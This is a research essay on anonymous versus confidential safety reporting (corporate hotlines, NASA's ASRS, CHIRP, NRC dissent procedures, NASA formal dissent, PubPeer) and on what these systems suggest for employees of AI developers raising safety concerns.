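Soltes, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested the hotlines of 250 randomly chosen large and medium-sized US companies by sending them four anonymous inquiries, about bribery, held-back invoices, harassment and discrimination. He also called their phone lines and followed the links to their reporting websites.

One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected number or a link to the wrong page. Some obstacles prevented anonymous reporting. At one company, the employee who answered the hotline said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. Another company's anonymous email address accepted messages only from employees' work accounts.

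Companies did much better once an inquiry got through, with more than 90% responding promptly. This agrees with the experiments in which people set aside similar budgets for anonymous and named reports, and here the companies didn't know anyone was testing them. But Soltes sent no named inquiries for comparison, and a prompt reply doesn't show that a company would have investigated properly. He also phrased the inquiries as requests for advice, partly to avoid setting off expensive investigations.

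About 13% of the companies discouraged anonymity in their codes of conduct, for instance by warning that anonymous reports may be impossible to investigate fully. Such a warning can be honest, but companies were more likely to discourage anonymity if a statistical model predicted weak internal controls or if they had broken more rules recently. The estimated chance of this was 10% for a company with one recent violation and 17% for a company with three. The companies that most need to hear from frightened employees may therefore be the most likely to discourage them from reporting.

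The replies also show how much depends on the reporter returning to answer questions. In the inquiry about holding back invoices, Soltes deliberately left unclear whether the company had still recorded the expense. Most companies asked for more information. Some called the practice a form of financial fraud, while others called it ordinary cash management as long as the accounts included the expense. Their answers differed because they were missing one fact, which the employee could easily have supplied.

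Soltes deliberately left the companies' questions unanswered. At the median NAVEX customer, 69% of anonymous reporters also don't return to answer questions, although some of their reports may need no follow-up.

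## Confidential reporting in aviation, health care and engineering

An investigator with a question about an anonymous hotline report can get an answer only if the reporter logs in again. Several safety-reporting systems in transport and engineering avoid this problem by asking for the reporter's name and keeping it from employers and regulators. The largest is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for US aviation. Reports to ASRS are confidential at first and become anonymous when NASA destroys its record of the reporter's name, after its analysts have finished asking questions.

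### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

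The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who used it. Six months later it had received no reports, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the reports could not go to the regulator. NASA, which has no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences, took over in April 1976. It received about 400 reports a month in the early period, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

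The FAA offered some immunity both times, so the change in who received the reports probably explains much of the difference. It may not explain all of it, because the FAA's deputy administrator also pushed for strong immunity incentives in the new system, and the union had reason to support that system because it had asked for NASA. Auditors were about as willing to report under a promise of confidentiality as anonymously, but this episode suggests that such a promise may bring in very few reports if it comes from someone who can punish the reporter.

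### How NASA handles the name

Each ASRS form has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. The FAA circular that governs the system, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), sets the rules for handling the strip. NASA first looks for reports about crimes and accidents. It must forward these to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so they are not confidential.

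Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff include experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. They combine reports of the same event into one record. Because the names are still attached, they can presumably tell whether two reports came from two people, which a safety lead often can't do with unsigned reports.

If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the reporter. Reynard, who directed the system in the 1990s, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that analysts make these calls before they remove the identification strip. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It also deletes the names of people and companies from the account, and the published version may identify the airport only as "ZZZ". Finally, NASA destroys the original report.

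Once NASA de-identifies a report, no one there knows who filed it, so neither NASA nor an airport or FAA office that receives the report can ask the reporter questions that come up later.

AOPA's *Safety reports by drone pilots encouraged* points out that the returned strip is the only proof connecting the reporter to the report. With it, an ASRS reporter can later prove having filed a report, which the anonymous reporter described in the first section might be unable to do. NASA no longer has the reporter's name, so it can't reveal it. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

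AOPA says NASA mails the strip back only if the reporter gave an address. Reporters can therefore apparently leave out their contact details, but they then give up both the follow-up call and the proof of filing.

### How many reports lead to a call

NASA's briefing gives figures for alerts, database searches and newsletter issues, but not for calls to people who file reports. Analysts make these calls during a detailed analysis that only some reports receive. According to AOPA, about 7% of reports reached the public database in 2018. If those are the reports that get the detailed analysis, NASA calls at most about seven of every 100 people who file reports.

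NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives so many reports that it could hardly phone many more of the people who file them. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 408 per working day. It received 8,846 in February 2026, though NASA says monthly intake now generally exceeds 10,000.

Most reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) come through airlines, not directly from the people who wrote them. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 government filing, NASA estimates that ASRS will receive about 126,000 reports a year. Airlines forward 107,100 of these from their own reporting programmes and pass on only selected data fields. If those fields leave out contact details, NASA can call back at most 15% of reporters.

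In the early 2000s, ASRS received about 38,000 reports a year, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* by Connell, a later director. People now send only about 18,900 a year directly to NASA, so the growth in reports doesn't show that more people are reporting directly to it. Many pilots report to their airline instead, under agreements between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA that give pilots limited immunity.

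This suggests that employees will report to their own employer in large numbers, which is encouraging for AI developers. But in the airlines' programmes, a union and a regulator are also parties to the agreement, so pilots don't have to rely on the company's word alone.

### What the immunity covers

The FAA makes two promises to people who report to NASA. The first is that it won't use a report, or anything derived from it, in action against anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Reynard calls this "use immunity" and considers it essential.

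The second promise matters when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. It may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

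The fourth condition is why reporters keep the strip. Reynard thinks a reporting system could conceivably succeed without this second promise. AOPA's article partly supports that, because about 42% of reports don't involve a broken rule. Their senders have little to gain from a waiver, although some may file just in case.

Neither promise would much help an engineer who thinks a safety test was too weak, because the engineer has usually broken no rule and fears a manager rather than a regulator. The FAA's circular covers fines and licences but not dismissal. The American railway system described below seems to go further, because NASA's filing also mentions protection from "employment action" under agreements with the railways.

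ASRS reporters also tend to write about their own actions. Reynard found human errors, often the reporter's own, in more than 70% of reports. A pilot who explains why they misread a chart can answer most questions an analyst might ask. But an engineer who criticizes a colleague's test may not know why the colleague designed it that way, so an analyst who calls the engineer gets only part of the explanation.

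### Asking questions without investigating

Reynard explains that the ASRS mandate also prohibits analysts from contacting the colleague, or anyone else besides the reporter, to verify or refute a report. The call to the reporter therefore makes a report clearer but doesn't establish whether it is right. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* confirms that NASA still doesn't verify reports and leaves investigation to the authorities that receive its information.

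If a report describes a serious hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to someone who can act on it. In February 2026, NASA issued 36 alerts, roughly one for every 250 reports that arrived that month. Reynard notes that even reports that look trivial in isolation sometimes point to a real problem when analysts read them together.

Most of the alerts that NASA presents as successes are about problems the recipient can check without the reporter's help. In one from 2023, a chart for pilots and a chart for air traffic controllers showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. An FAA office compared the charts, found the discrepancy and expected to have it corrected by October. If an engineer reported that a team had tested the wrong model version, an investigator could likewise check that without the engineer's help.

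Another case is closer to technical dissent. The FAA had approved a solar power plant in the California desert, but pilots complained that its mirrors were dazzling them. NASA issued an alert, and the plant eventually repositioned the mirrors. No single pilot had to convince the FAA that its approval was wrong, because many pilots had seen the glare themselves. By contrast, very few people see a safety test before a model goes on sale.

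### A British system that refuses anonymous reports

The Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) is a British charity that takes reports about aviation and shipping. *Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP)* (2024), a circular from Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, explains that CHIRP refuses anonymous reports because it could not ask the reporter for information it might need to resolve the problem, or tell the reporter what had happened. Its maritime programme is also "confidential (not anonymous)", according to *CHIRP Maritime* (2021), a notice from the marine contractors' association IMCA.

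Both reasons apply fully to an unsigned letter but less to a two-way anonymous channel, where the reporter can answer questions and read the outcome. But the median follow-up rate on NAVEX's hotlines was only 31%, so CHIRP would still lose contact with many reporters if it switched to such a channel.

CHIRP stays in touch with reporters for longer than ASRS does. The staff member who handles a report knows who wrote it and can ask for clarification. CHIRP's *What we do* explains that it takes a concern to an outside agency only if the reporter consents, then tells the reporter what the agency did. Before closing the case, CHIRP checks whether the reporter is happy with the outcome. It deletes the personal data only after that.

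| | ASRS | CHIRP's aviation programme |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | About 126,000 expected | 489 accepted in 2023–24 |
| Anonymous reports | Apparently possible, but without a call or a receipt | Refused |
| When staff can contact the reporter | Until they return the strip | Until they close the case |
| Who decides where a concern goes | NASA | CHIRP, with the reporter's consent |
| What the reporter hears back | A receipt and general safety news | What the agency did about the concern |

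CHIRP can do this because it receives relatively few reports. Its *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024) lists staff equivalent to 2.2 full-time employees, who received 570 reports that year, or about 260 each. ASRS had 28 full- and part-time staff in 2018, according to AOPA. It received 94,302 reports in 2017, or about 3,400 per staff member. An AI developer would probably receive few enough technical concerns to follow CHIRP's example.

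Knowing a reporter's name doesn't guarantee that they will answer follow-up questions. CHIRP rejected 63 aviation reports that year, some because they were incomplete and it couldn't get back in touch with the reporter. Others had no safety value or were about pay and conditions. Even if all 63 had been rejected for lack of contact, they would make up only about 11% of the reports CHIRP received, which suggests that losing contact is a fairly small problem for it.

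### Railways and buildings

NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for American railways, on behalf of the rail regulator. Its forms are nearly identical to those of ASRS, and NASA uses the same method to remove anything that could identify the reporter. The filing describes C3RS as confidential but includes no rule on whether NASA accepts a report without a name.

NASA expects its railway reporting system, C3RS, to receive about 4,000 reports a year. It estimates that processing costs about $3 million a year for C3RS and the same for its aviation system, or roughly $750 per railway report and $24 per aviation report. The aviation figure is low partly because airlines collect most of the reports and pass them on. On that budget, analysts can't discuss many aviation reports at length with the people who filed them.

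CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) collects concerns about buildings and other structures. Its British founders modeled it on ASRS in 2005, and in 2025 England's building safety regulator appointed it the official voluntary reporting system for structural and fire safety until at least 2028, according to *CROSS-UK named as the official Voluntary Occurrence Reporting System* (2025), an announcement from the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE).

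According to IStructE, CROSS collects reporters' personal details so that it can verify their reports and contact them if necessary, and it keeps those details confidential. CHIRP wants names for similar reasons. CROSS is therefore designed for confidential reports, although IStructE does not say that it bans anonymous ones outright.

AI developers could copy how CROSS divides the work. Its American branch removes identifying details before a panel of experts judges a report's quality and truth, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Confidential reporting on structural safety*. This prevents the experts from marking a report down out of dislike for its author, while CROSS can still contact the author with questions.

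Withholding the author's name also keeps the panel from knowing whether the author understands the subject. The person who holds the name could tell the panel that the author has run such tests for years, as long as enough people fit that description to keep the author anonymous.

### A hospital version of ASRS

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public hospital system, began consulting NASA and other outside experts on patient safety in 1997. It asked NASA to help it build a medical copy of ASRS, and the two signed an agreement in May 2000. Connell describes the result, the Patient Safety Reporting System, as a proof of concept for medicine. As with ASRS, staff sent confidential reports to a body outside the hospitals.

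Connell credits part of the system's progress to a statute that shields the department's patient-safety data from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents. A confidential system needs similar protection for as long as it keeps names, because a court could otherwise order it to hand them over. ASRS limits this risk by returning the strip soon after analysis, while CHIRP accepts the risk for longer so that it can stay in contact with reporters.

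Connell reports that hospital staff were sending in useful safety information, but doesn't compare it with what they reported anonymously or under their own names. The hospital system therefore shows that the aviation design can work in another field, but not whether confidentiality brought in more or better reports.

### One employer's dispute

These systems are better at spreading warnings than at resolving disputes. Connell writes that ASRS does not monitor or demand corrective action, because taking sides could make people less willing to report. *Voluntary and Confidential Reporting*, from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, warns that confidential reporting is the wrong route for anyone who wants somebody punished.

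An AI version of ASRS could still be useful. If it told every developer that a team had tested an old version of a model by mistake, the others could add an automatic version check without knowing which company had made the mistake. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that information kept in a company's own system doesn't reach the rest of the industry, and that a company may be tempted to suppress reports that make it look bad. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample, so ten reports of weak tests would not show how common weak tests are.

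The engineer who thinks the test conversations were too short instead wants a better test of one particular model before it goes on sale. De-identification makes that harder. A pilot's report about a confusing chart still makes sense without the pilot's name, the airline and the flight number, and thousands of pilots could have written it. If NASA removed the developer, the model and the test from the engineer's report, nobody would know what to retest. If NASA left them in, the developer might narrow the author down to five people within minutes.

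The schemes also differ in how late someone can question the reporter. Suppose an analyst phones the engineer, who explains that an earlier model began to misbehave after 40 exchanges. The analyst returns the strip and sends the concern to the developer's safety lead. The lead replies that the team has since changed the training to prevent this, and asks whether the engineer has any reason to think the change failed. Nobody can ask the engineer under ASRS's rules, because the strip has been returned. CHIRP's rules would keep the case open at this stage, so a staff member could ask the engineer and pass on the answer.

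CHIRP will also take up a dispute with an employer. In its circular, the Civil Aviation Authority invites reports from people who have exhausted their company's procedures without getting the problem addressed. In 2023–24 CHIRP passed on concerns about fatigue, rosters and absence policies, and the regulator then inspected some companies more closely. Some of those companies changed their policies as a result.

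Those cases were easier to pursue confidentially than a dispute over a model test would be. A roster affects hundreds of crew members, so an inspector can ask to see it without exposing whoever reported it. CHIRP also depends on a regulator that can inspect airlines. Without similar access to a developer's test records, an outside body for AI could only forward the engineer's concern and hope for a reply.

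Whoever relays the questions also has to understand them. ASRS employs people who have flown aircraft or directed air traffic, and CHIRP consults boards of volunteer specialists. An ombudsperson who has never tested a model might turn the safety lead's question about the change in training into a vague request for more detail, and the engineer would then answer the wrong question. Formal dissent procedures avoid this problem by letting the two sides argue directly, but the engineer has to give up confidentiality to use them.

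## Procedures for technical dissent and their need for the author

Some government agencies let employees formally challenge a technical decision and promise them a reasoned answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, does this through its Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) process. The process relies on the dissent's author at nearly every step, and the NRC doesn't accept anonymous DPOs.

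### A dispute over a diesel generator

Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC’s Decision Making*, describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test run. These generators supply power if the plant loses its outside electricity. The licence let the reactor run for up to 10 days with one generator, but the repair would take far longer, so the owner asked the NRC for 21 days and then for 62. The NRC agreed, and at least one of its own employees filed a formal objection. (Lochbaum followed the NRC for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes it.)

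People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether 62 days was safe, because they could differ on how likely the remaining generator was to fail, a number nobody can look up. Suppose, to use simplified and invented numbers, that the chance of losing outside power is 1 in 10,000 on any given day, or about 0.6% over 62 days. If the remaining generator fails to start 1 time in 100, the chance of having no power at all is about 1 in 16,000. An objector who thinks that whatever destroyed the first generator may also have damaged the second might put its chance of failing at 1 in 5, which raises the risk to about 1 in 800.

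The objector's estimate may rest on experience that nobody wrote down, such as having seen similar engines fail soon after each other, so the reviewers would have to ask about it. The reviewers will also usually have a reply, for example that mechanics inspected the second generator and found nothing wrong. The objector might accept that, or answer that the inspection couldn't have revealed the kind of crack that caused the explosion. If nobody can ask the objector, the reviewers have to judge whether their own reply is good enough.

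A technical dispute can therefore take several exchanges, and the reviewers can lose contact with the author at any of them. If they need three answers and a named author supplies each one 90% of the time, they get all three in 73% of cases. At the median company in NAVEX's hotline data, only 31% of anonymous reporters came back. If all of those reporters answered the first question, and 80% of those still in contact answered each of the next two, the reviewers would get all three answers in only 20% of anonymous cases. Someone with a technical argument to defend may return more often than the average hotline user, but would have to return far more often to close that gap.

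### The NRC's process step by step

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) process in about 1976, apparently because people were raising technical concerns in public. The current rules are in a management directive (NRC, 2023). Employees and contractors can use the process to challenge an established position, such as one in a signed report or letter. The NRC expects them to discuss the disagreement informally with managers first. For drafts, the NRC has a separate Non-Concurrence Process, in which someone reviewing a document declines to approve it and explains why.

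| Step | Goal in business days | What the author does |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 10 | Files a form and discusses it with the programme manager if necessary |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | 10 | Meets the decision-maker, and withdraws the DPO if satisfied |
| Forming a panel | 10 | Proposes possible members |
| Panel review and report | 75 | Meets the panel and agrees a summary of the issues |
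| Decision | 30 | May meet the decision-maker before or after the decision |
| Appeal | 15 to file, 77 to resolve | Explains the technical flaws in the decision |

The steps before the appeal add up to the NRC's overall goal of 135 business days, or about six months.

On the form, the author has to summarize the NRC's position, explain what is wrong with it, propose alternatives, and describe what could happen if the NRC doesn't change it. The author also rates the safety significance, urgency and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low. A programme manager screens the submission, mainly to check that it belongs in the process. Allegations of fraud or misconduct go to the inspector general instead.

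If the author and the decision-maker can't settle the dispute quickly, the NRC forms a panel, normally of three people. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and can't be the author's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. No member should have authority over the author, and the NRC tries to avoid anyone who helped form the disputed position. The NRC normally chooses one member from the author's list of suggestions.

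The NRC followed that last rule when an employee objected to how it was closing a safety issue known as GSI-191. The employee thought the review had concentrated on compliance instead of whether the NRC had dealt with the underlying safety problem. The NRC chose two members of the panel and the employee chose the third. That third member doesn't have to agree with the employee to be useful, since someone the employee trusts to understand the subject may recognize an argument that the employee has put badly.

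The panel then meets the author and writes a short summary of the issues, which it sends to the author for "comment and consensus". This may be the most important step, because the panel's review and any appeal cover only the issues in the summary. If the panel misunderstands the objection and nobody corrects the summary, the NRC may spend six months reviewing the wrong issue, and the author can't raise the right one on appeal.

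If an author doesn't respond within 10 business days, the NRC panel may proceed on its own understanding of the form. The same rule would presumably apply to an anonymous author who never checked for messages, and the panel could not tell whether silence meant agreement.

The panel interviews anyone it needs to, reviews records and can bring in outside experts, but its conclusions aren't binding. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision, and has an obvious reason to defend the document. Dissatisfied employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. When the process ends, employees must carry out any work the decision requires of them, even if they still disagree.

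By these goals, a routine decision on Palo Verde would have come about four months after the 62 days ended. Under the NRC's rules, officials should act sooner if a submission seems to involve an immediate danger. But an AI developer approaching a release date would need a much faster process, and would probably do better to copy the Non-Concurrence Process, which people can use before a decision is final.

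### Confidential, but not anonymous

The NRC's directive excludes submissions whose author is "entirely unknown". Officials may pass them to investigators, the inspector general or the staff who handle allegations, but a DPO panel won't review them.

An author can submit confidentially by giving an unsigned form to a manager, or to the DPO programme manager, who agrees to act as a "surrogate". The surrogate knows who wrote the form and relays messages between the author and everyone else. NASA's aviation analysts can call a reporter only until they return the identification strip, but the surrogate can keep relaying questions throughout the process. The author can also choose a manager who knows the subject, which makes technical questions less likely to be garbled.

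The NRC warns that a surrogate can't always protect the author's identity, and that its records are subject to freedom-of-information requests. On the form, it also asks the author to list the people they have already discussed the matter with and roughly when. Those people will probably recognize the written argument. Authors can skip the discussion if there are "extenuating circumstances", and those who want to hide their identity would need to.

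In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, Harrison (2018) writes that the NRC already accepts anonymous DPOs. Unless the rules were different then, Harrison probably meant unsigned forms submitted through a surrogate.

Harrison also writes that confidentiality isn't practical in the Non-Concurrence Process. Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin’ at the NRC*, illustrates why with an inspection report whose signature block lists the ten people who reviewed the draft. If one of them had refused to concur, the refusal would have appeared beside their name, so the people best placed to catch a mistake before a decision are also the easiest to identify.

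The DPO process depends much more on the author's answers than on the author's name. The NRC tells panels to disregard the author's qualifications and possible motives. This instruction protects a junior employee with a good argument, although a panel probably could not follow it strictly when the argument rests on the author's experience.

In principle, a two-way anonymous channel could support much of the process. The author could correct the panel's summary, read the decision and answer the agency's reply without giving a name. Some parts would need changes. For instance, the NRC lets employees prepare their case during working hours by agreement with their supervisor. The agency would also have to confirm that an anonymous appellant was an employee and not a contractor. The bigger problem is that nobody could know in advance which anonymous authors would keep answering. A surrogate could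 at least go and find the author for the panel.

### Fear of using the process

Many NRC employees have worried that using the process would hurt their careers. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains an internal study of reprisal that discusses a 1994 staff survey, in which 25% of respondents thought the climate for using the process was favourable and 40% thought it wasn't. Some employees believed that filing was "suicidal to your career".

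The general climate later improved. In 1998, 45% of employees thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC, compared with 77% in 2015, though most of that improvement came before 2009. Views about the formal processes look less encouraging:

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to use the DPO or Non-Concurrence Process | 69% | About 62% |
| Expect it to harm a career | 18% | About a third |

The 2012 figures come from Lochbaum and the 2015 figures from the NRC's study. The questions may not have been identical, so the apparent decline is uncertain. In 2015, about half of employees also said they didn't know how using the processes would affect a career.

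In 2015, roughly 15% of respondents said they would not use the processes, and 82% of that group, or about 12% of all respondents, gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. For these people, having to involve at least one other person who knows their name could be a real obstacle. Anonymity might still bring in objections from fewer than 12% of the staff, because most of them may have nothing to object to.

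NRC employees rarely submit DPOs. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, infers from the numbering of public case files that they submit fewer than a dozen a year. Even 12 would be about one for every 250 respondents to the 2012 survey. The low number isn't necessarily a bad sign. Harrison notes that NRC staff make thousands of decisions a year and settle an unknown number of disagreements informally, and that the number of formal objections can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

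Better evidence about retaliation would come from people who have used the process, but there are very few of them. The NRC surveyed past submitters in 2013 and 2016 but removed the results from the study before releasing it, saying the small numbers could identify people. Lochbaum obtained an uncensored copy from confidential sources. About nine DPO submitters seem to have answered in 2013. In 2016, 100% of respondents reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum acknowledges that there may have been only one respondent.

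The NRC had a reasonable concern about the figures it removed, even though they were also embarrassing. If everyone who answers a survey gives the same answer, anyone who knows that a particular colleague took part also knows what that colleague said. Lochbaum goes too far in calling the NRC's reason bogus on the grounds that the survey was anonymous and the page names nobody.

A 2010 inspector general audit described in the study found several cases of employees receiving a lower performance score in the period immediately after they filed a non-concurrence. The auditors couldn't establish that the filing was the cause. The study also found what appeared to be only five reports of reprisal in three years, but notes that employees who suffer reprisal may be afraid to report it. The evidence that employees fear retaliation is much stronger than the evidence that it occurs.

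### Whether the process changes decisions

Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the DPO and Non-Concurrence processes from interviews, written comments and earlier reviews. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the processes worked well, while the managers who had decided the cases mostly thought that they took too much staff time. Harrison called this the project's biggest challenge, because the NRC needed to improve its reviews while spending fewer hours on them.

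The quick settlement step in the current directive partly addresses this. Harrison recommended settling more disagreements before they reached a panel, and the NRC now tries to arrange an early meeting between the author and the decision-maker. If they can sort out a misunderstanding in an hour, the NRC saves months of work. An anonymous author would miss that opportunity unless a channel allowed something close to a live conversation.

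Employees sometimes win. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes a case at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, where NRC inspectors reported five violations. An NRC employee objected that the plant hadn't broken any requirement, and a three-person panel agreed that the NRC lacked justification for its actions. Another panel substantiated an employee's claim that the NRC had improperly dismissed safety concerns at a different plant.

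These two cases don't give a success rate, and the Union of Concerned Scientists had reason to publicize cases in which the NRC was wrong. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's review of US government dissent channels, found few public cases in which dissent led to change or serious reconsideration. But some successes may not be public, because there may be no panel report if a manager accepts an objection at the first meeting.

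Making objections more visible might also encourage people to use the process. Harrison reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, which has its own procedure for differing opinions, got better staff survey results after it made those opinions much more visible. Publicity can conflict with confidentiality, but when the NRC publishes a case file, its author can ask for their name to be removed, so colleagues can read the objection and the response without necessarily learning who raised it.

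The process may change further. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) draws on a June 2025 workshop where former NRC commissioners, managers and staff discussed how to improve the agency's culture. The NRC has since reorganized. In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the agency for non-concurrences filed by its staff. These can help Congress judge the NRC's decisions because they contain technical reasoning, but an employee who expects politicians to read an objection may be more hesitant to file it.

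### NASA and the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers worried about the damage had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. NASA (2013) traces its protection of dissenting opinions to the findings and recommendations of the board that investigated the accident.

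An anonymous hotline would probably not have solved those engineers' main problem. They had asked for pictures because they didn't yet have the evidence to show that the damage was dangerous. They needed someone with more authority to take a disputed judgment seriously and help them find out whether they were right. Managers would have learned little from an unsigned note saying that the foam might have damaged the wing.

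NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* now lets people take such disputes to higher levels under three conditions. The disagreement must have a sound rationale, the person must consider it important enough for higher-level managers to review, and the person must specifically ask NASA to record and resolve it. A disagreement doesn't qualify if the person prefers another option but can live with the decision.

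NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) explains that a dissent can go up through successive levels of management as far as the head of the agency. Specialists called technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety and health, are responsible for guiding it through the process. NASA renamed the procedure from "Dissenting Opinion" to "Formal Dissent" in 2020.

The two sides are supposed to try to settle the disagreement before it goes to the next level of management. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* says that even a failed attempt is useful, because it helps them present the issue more efficiently at that level. By then, each side has heard the other's best reply. An anonymous dissenter could do some of this in writing, but the managers would have to wait for each answer, and that delay matters more before a launch than in a dispute over an inspection report.

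Harrison lists the option to submit differing views anonymously as one of NASA's practices. The one-line entry doesn't explain how NASA resolves these views or how often people use the option. Still, it suggests that an agency can accept anonymous dissent while also running a procedure that works best with a named author.

The US Department of Energy also has a DPO process. Harrison consulted the department's DPO contact at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, and notes that the department uses an ombudsman. These details do not show whether the process accepts anonymous or confidential dissent.

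POGO distinguishes dissent channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. This distinction helps explain why agencies differ. The second kind exists mostly at agencies where the dissent is mainly technical. An unsigned letter can be enough for leaders to learn that someone objects to a decision, but it is less likely to be enough for a panel that has to work out whether the objection is right.

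### Criticism that anyone can check

Scientific publishing provides the strongest counterexample. PubPeer is a website where people comment on published papers, often anonymously. A common criticism is that a paper presents the same image as the result of two different experiments. The commenter can post the images side by side and mark the features that match, and anyone can then compare them with the paper without knowing who the commenter is or what their motive was.

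A duplicated image doesn't show how the duplication happened. The paper's authors may have inserted the wrong file by accident, or they may have invented a result. Only they can produce the original images and explain the duplication, so an investigator would question them next, not the commenter. In the generator dispute, by contrast, the objector had the missing information.

PubPeer also has advantages that an unsigned letter lacks. Commenters can reply to a paper's authors anonymously, as in a two-way anonymous channel. The discussion is public, so if a commenter disappears, someone else who understands the point can take it up. This could help even in disputes about judgment, such as whether an experiment was large enough to support its conclusion, because other experts can read the paper's methods and continue the argument. If a company shows a confidential test report to only three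 people, it can't expect one of them to defend an objection after the person who raised it disappears.

Even an obvious duplication may go uncorrected, because the journal's editors decide whether to correct or retract the paper, and a PubPeer comment doesn't oblige them to do either. PubPeer is therefore good evidence that anonymous technical criticism can be easy to check, but weaker evidence that anyone will act on it.

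A single objection can contain both claims that can be checked against documents and claims that depend on judgment. In the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), which concerns a nuclear plant, a panel ruled on an employee's points one by one. The employee complained that an NRC report didn't say who had identified an organizational problem in one department. The panel reread the relevant section and concluded that the plant's operator had identified it. If the employee had been anonymous, it would have made little difference to that answer.

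The panel also considered whether a search for similar weaknesses in other departments had gone far enough. It judged that it had, noting that the search had covered several departments and found one with similar potential. The author could have mattered a great deal here, because someone who knew of a reason to suspect a department outside the search could have changed the panel's mind. A preference for a longer search probably couldn't have. The engineer who thinks a model's test conversations were too short is making the same kind of claim.

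It would make sense to separate a technical objection into its parts before deciding how much it needs its author. Reviewers can check a date, a calculation or a duplicated image straight away, whoever sent it. To assess a claim that something was insufficient, they need the author's reasons, which an anonymous author can include from the start, along with an answer to the most likely reply. This won't anticipate everything, but it lets reviewers test the author's reasoning instead of their own guess at it.

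The NRC's cases can't show how much a panel loses without the author, because anonymous objections don't reach a panel. To measure this, researchers could take old objections that later evidence has settled, give the same written version to several panels, and let a random half of the panels question the author. They could then compare how often each half reached the right answer. If questioning the author matters mainly for disputes about judgment, the panels that did so should do clearly better on those disputes, and the two halves should do about equally well on objections that documents can settle.

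## What is known about AI developers

Aviation and nuclear regulators have decades of experience with reported safety concerns. Direct evidence about AI developers is much newer and consists mostly of laws and company promises. It shows which anonymous channels are supposed to exist, but not how many concerns come through them or how many the companies resolve.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about the limits of their models and safeguards, and can't all be relied on to share what they know. They said confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns outside the company. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because those laws focus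 on illegal activity and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signers. An engineer who thinks a safety test was too weak has the same problem, since a weak test is usually legal.

The signers asked companies to set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to punish criticism or forbid it by contract. In return, they accepted that employees should use such a process, if it is adequate, before going public.

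The signers didn't define "verifiably". They presumably wanted employees to be able to check that a system hides their identity, rather than take their employer's word for it. That is reasonable if, as Marcum and Young argue, many channels that companies call anonymous are only confidential. The signers didn't ask for a way for employees to answer investigators' questions, although a recipient with relevant expertise would probably need to ask fewer.

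Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names. All four current OpenAI employees did so, compared with two of the seven former ones. The only current employee who signed by name worked at Google DeepMind. The group is tiny and self-selected, but the pattern is consistent with people who have a job to lose being the most afraid.

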